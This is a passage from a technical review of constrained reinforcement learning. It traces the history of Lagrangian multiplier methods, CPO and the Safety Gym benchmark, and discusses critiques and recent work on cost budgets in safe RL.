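Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, returned to the running multiplier and made it easier to use. They add the constraint to the reward as a penalty signal and slowly adjust its weight during training. The penalized reward is an ordinary reward, so the learner can use software written for unconstrained problems. Like Borkar, they keep the dual problem and need neither the transition model nor the linear program, but they again give up the randomized optimum.

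In 2019 these methods had been used in practice, but there was no bound on how much reward they might lose. Paternain and colleagues observed that these methods update the policy faster than the multipliers, so in effect they solve the dual problem. The loss therefore depends on the duality gap, and the theorem that the gap is zero over all policies gave the first general reason to expect the loss to be small. For a neural network, the gap is small only if the network can approximate every policy well. Paternain and colleagues claim in their list of contributions that their algorithm converges to the optimal solution, but later claim only that it converges to a locally optimal, feasible one. The weaker claim is safer for neural networks because gradient steps can stop at a local maximum of the Lagrangian.

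The 2019 strong duality theorem brought occupancy measures back into the deep learning literature, though only in its proof. In their 2026 paper on weakly communicating models, Yu and colleagues call strong duality central to many CMDP algorithms and cite the 2019 theorem for it. But Calvo-Fullana and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the dual value can be correct even when the policy is wrong.

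### Discounted training, undiscounted reports

Papers on deep safe reinforcement learning often train policies on discounted costs but report the undiscounted sum of costs over an episode.

Discounting makes learning easier. A bound like CPO's is infinite at γ = 1. A discounted value depends only on the state. In an episode of fixed length, the best action also depends on the time left, so the network would need that as an input. Discounting also reduces noise. If the costs at 1,000 steps are independent and have the same variance, their plain sum has about 20 times the variance of their discounted sum with γ = 0.99.

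Someone who has to answer for accidents wants a count of them, in which a late collision weighs as much as an early one.

A multiplier λ updated during training can connect discounted costs to a limit on episode cost. Tessler and colleagues guide the policy with a penalty signal that can differ from the constrained quantity. A program can likewise improve the policy using discounted costs and update λ using the measured episode cost, so that λ rises until the measured cost meets the limit. For the machine with γ = 0.8, λ would hover around 4, where the discounted values tie, although the correct value for the long-run average is 3. The error is harmless there because the machine offers only one way to trade reward for repairs.

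When a learner can choose among several harmful actions, discounting their costs can change which one it prefers. Suppose two shortcuts earn the same reward and cause the same damage, one immediately and the other after 200 steps. With γ = 0.99, the learner counts the delayed damage at 13% of its size and chooses that shortcut. Raising the multiplier λ makes both shortcuts less attractive and can reduce the cost the policy incurs, but the learner still prefers the one whose damage comes later.

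Achiam and colleagues write the limit on the raw discounted cost as d, while *TRC* (2023), describing the same method, writes it as d/(1−γ). At γ = 0.99, the same value of d therefore means a limit 100 times as large in the second paper.

### Safety Gym

By 2019 each group was testing its methods on its own tasks. OpenAI introduced a common set, *Safety Gym*, in a post dated 21 November 2019. In the accompanying paper, *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei proposed constrained reinforcement learning as the standard way to state safety requirements during learning, and described the CMDP as the de facto formalism for it.

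Proponents of constrained reinforcement learning argue that the task and the safety requirement should be specified separately. A designer who combines them in one reward has to choose a penalty without knowing, before training, which one will produce the required level of safety. A fixed penalty also doesn't guarantee safe behaviour during training. Proponents prefer constraints to general multi-objective methods because safety requirements usually have a saturation point, marked by the constraint's budget, beyond which reducing unsafe behaviour further has no practical benefit.

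Safety Gym has three simulated robots: a simple one that turns and moves, a wheeled car and a four-legged "Doggo". The tasks are to reach a goal, press a button or push a box. Each combination of robot and task has one version without hazards and two with them, so there are 18 constrained problems. The hazards include forbidden areas, fragile vases and moving objects called gremlins. The layout changes at random in every episode, so the robot can't memorize a route. The reward and the costs are separate signals, and by default each cost is 1 for a step with an unsafe interaction and 0 otherwise.

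Ray and colleagues compared five algorithms on all 18 problems with three random seeds each. Four were versions of PPO and TRPO, two standard methods for training neural-network policies, each with a running multiplier and without a constraint. The fifth was CPO. The table gives averages relative to unconstrained PPO. "Excess" is the cost above the limit at the end of training, and "cost rate" is the cost per step over the whole of training.

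| Algorithm | Reward | Excess | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, unconstrained | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO, unconstrained | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO with multiplier | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO with multiplier | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

If the limit were 25 and unconstrained PPO reached a cost of 75, CPO's excess of 0.59 would mean a cost of about 55, while the multiplier methods would end at about 26. This reverses the 2017 ranking, and Ray and colleagues, one of whom had led the work on CPO, call it surprising. A likely cause is that the multiplier keeps rising as long as the measured cost is over the limit, whatever caused the excess. CPO starts afresh at each update, so if its estimates are off in the same direction every time, nothing accumulates to correct them.

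The multiplier methods came close to the constraint limits, as one would hope from duality theory, but they earned only a quarter to a third of the unconstrained reward. We can't tell from the table how much of this loss the constraints make unavoidable. In the machine example, the linear program gives the constrained optimum, 11/7, which is 73% of the unconstrained 15/7, so we can measure how far a learner falls short. Nobody can solve the linear program for Doggo, where some of the lost reward may come from a multiplier that rose too high, a local maximum, or a policy that switches near a tie.

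Ray and colleagues rank every agent that breaks its constraint below every agent that meets it. Under this rule, CPO ranks below both multiplier methods, although it earned more than twice the reward of either. The same preference violated the axioms of independence and continuity in the machine example.

### What happened to the budgets

In operations research, the cost limit came from outside factors such as a contract or the patience of people waiting. Ray and colleagues call the limit a hyperparameter that a human selects. Safety Gym supplies costs but leaves the limits to the system's designer.

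The number of constraints also shrank. The theory allows any number, with a separate multiplier showing how much reward is lost to each. Safety Gym reports a separate cost for each kind of hazard, but the experiments combine them into one constraint. A step that touches a vase counts the same as a step that hits a gremlin, so the robot can swap one for the other without changing its total cost. Achiam and colleagues also used a single constraint in every experiment, although their method allows several.

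The cost limit also came to be applied to training. The constraint in a CMDP applies to a single policy, and the theory doesn't account for costs incurred while finding that policy. Ray and colleagues therefore report the cost rate, the average cost per step over training, to measure the harm done during learning. If an episode has 1,000 steps and the limit is 25, the average training episode met the limit when the cost rate was at most 0.025. They concede that this measure can't distinguish steady behaviour from swings. The machine that alternates between "always fast" and "always slow" would have exactly the right cost rate without ever having a good policy.

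Safety Gym also has a starting distribution, because each episode begins with a random layout. The constraint holds on average over layouts, so a robot may exceed the limit in crowded ones if it stays far enough below it in easy ones.

### Is a budget on expected cost a safety requirement?

The common objection is that an average is a poor measure of safety. A robot limited to an average of 25 unsafe steps per episode may take 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. Tossing a coin between "always fast" and "always slow" concentrates the machine's repairs in the same way.

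Ray and colleagues treat expected cost as one of several possible constraints in constrained reinforcement learning, and they list three stricter ones from other papers.

- A chance constraint limits the probability that the total cost of a run reaches some level.
- A limit on conditional value at risk applies to the average cost of the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. *TRC* uses this in place of CPO's expected cost.
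- A state-wise constraint limits the expected cost of the next action separately in every state.

A chance constraint becomes an ordinary budget if the state records the cost so far, because the probability of reaching the level is the expected value of a cost of 1 charged at the end when the total reaches it. State-wise limits are easier to handle, since they add one linear inequality per state to the linear program, Σ_a c(s,a)x(s,a) ≤ d·x(s). The optimal policy then no longer depends on the starting state, because each state has its own set of permitted action probabilities. If the operator limits the probability of a breakdown to 5/24 at each Working step, the best policy runs fast with probability 5/12 even when the machine starts in Repair.

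Stricter constraints are harder to learn from experience. If a disaster happens in one run out of a thousand, a batch of 100 runs contains none about nine times out of ten, which leaves the learner no examples from which to estimate its probability. One way around this is to bound the tail using the mean and variance. By Cantelli's inequality, a quantity exceeds its mean by three standard deviations or more with probability at most 1/10. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) takes its name from this inequality and builds on CPO's trust-region update. The safety margin can be large. The 5/12 policy has a standard deviation of 0.087, so a margin of three standard deviations is 0.26, almost twice the whole budget.

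The 2025 work on SB-TRPO proposes a budget of zero, which avoids the drawback of constraining only an average but makes the problem infeasible wherever some risk is unavoidable. An expected budget is a reasonable requirement for frequent, minor harms such as repairs. For rare, severe harms it is a weak one, even in methods called "safe".

Another critique is that a designer who can misspecify a reward can also misspecify a cost, so constraints may only move the problem from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that people can train cost functions from human judgments, as they do reward functions. They also conjecture that costs carry over between tasks better than rewards do. A reward for assembling one product may be useless for another, but "do not physically strike a human" applies to any job. This is plausible, but the Safety Gym experiments don't test it because all their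 costs are hand-written.

### The CMDP in 2025 and 2026

Later work has extended the methods and benchmarks of 2017–2019 more than it has replaced them. *GUARD* (2023) builds a larger benchmark on top of Safety Gym. Agnihotri and colleagues adapted CPO to long-run average costs, keeping its trust region and its requirement that each new policy satisfy the constraints. Researchers still disagree over multipliers. In 2025, Ma and colleagues' method without multipliers did better than a primal-dual one, but on a single task.

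Theorists now use deep learning's applications to motivate much smaller models. Yu and colleagues open their 2026 paper with autonomous driving, robotics, healthcare and large language models, which they say can all be naturally formulated as CMDPs. For language models they cite Safe RLHF (Dai et al., 2023), which learns a reward for helpfulness and a cost for harmfulness from human comparisons and adjusts a multiplier between them during training. The learning algorithm that Yu and colleagues propose assumes that rewards and transition probabilities are linear in a known list of features. It also requires as input the amount of slack that some policy leaves in the constraint, but not the policy itself.

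In October 2026, Zaccaria and colleagues gave the first finite-time guarantee covering both reward and constraint for a learner that sees only noisy observations and doesn't know the model. The guarantee holds for the average over the policies produced in training, so the last policy may earn low reward or violate the constraint. It also assumes that the learner keeps a fixed window of recent observations and actions, so it doesn't cover deep networks that compress the history.

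When the model is known and small enough, researchers still use the older theory, as in the reach-avoid policies of Omidi and colleagues and the sensor scheduler of Sun and Pappas. Baas and colleagues could also bound how far their clinical-trial policy was from the optimum, which is not possible in any of the deep-learning experiments above.
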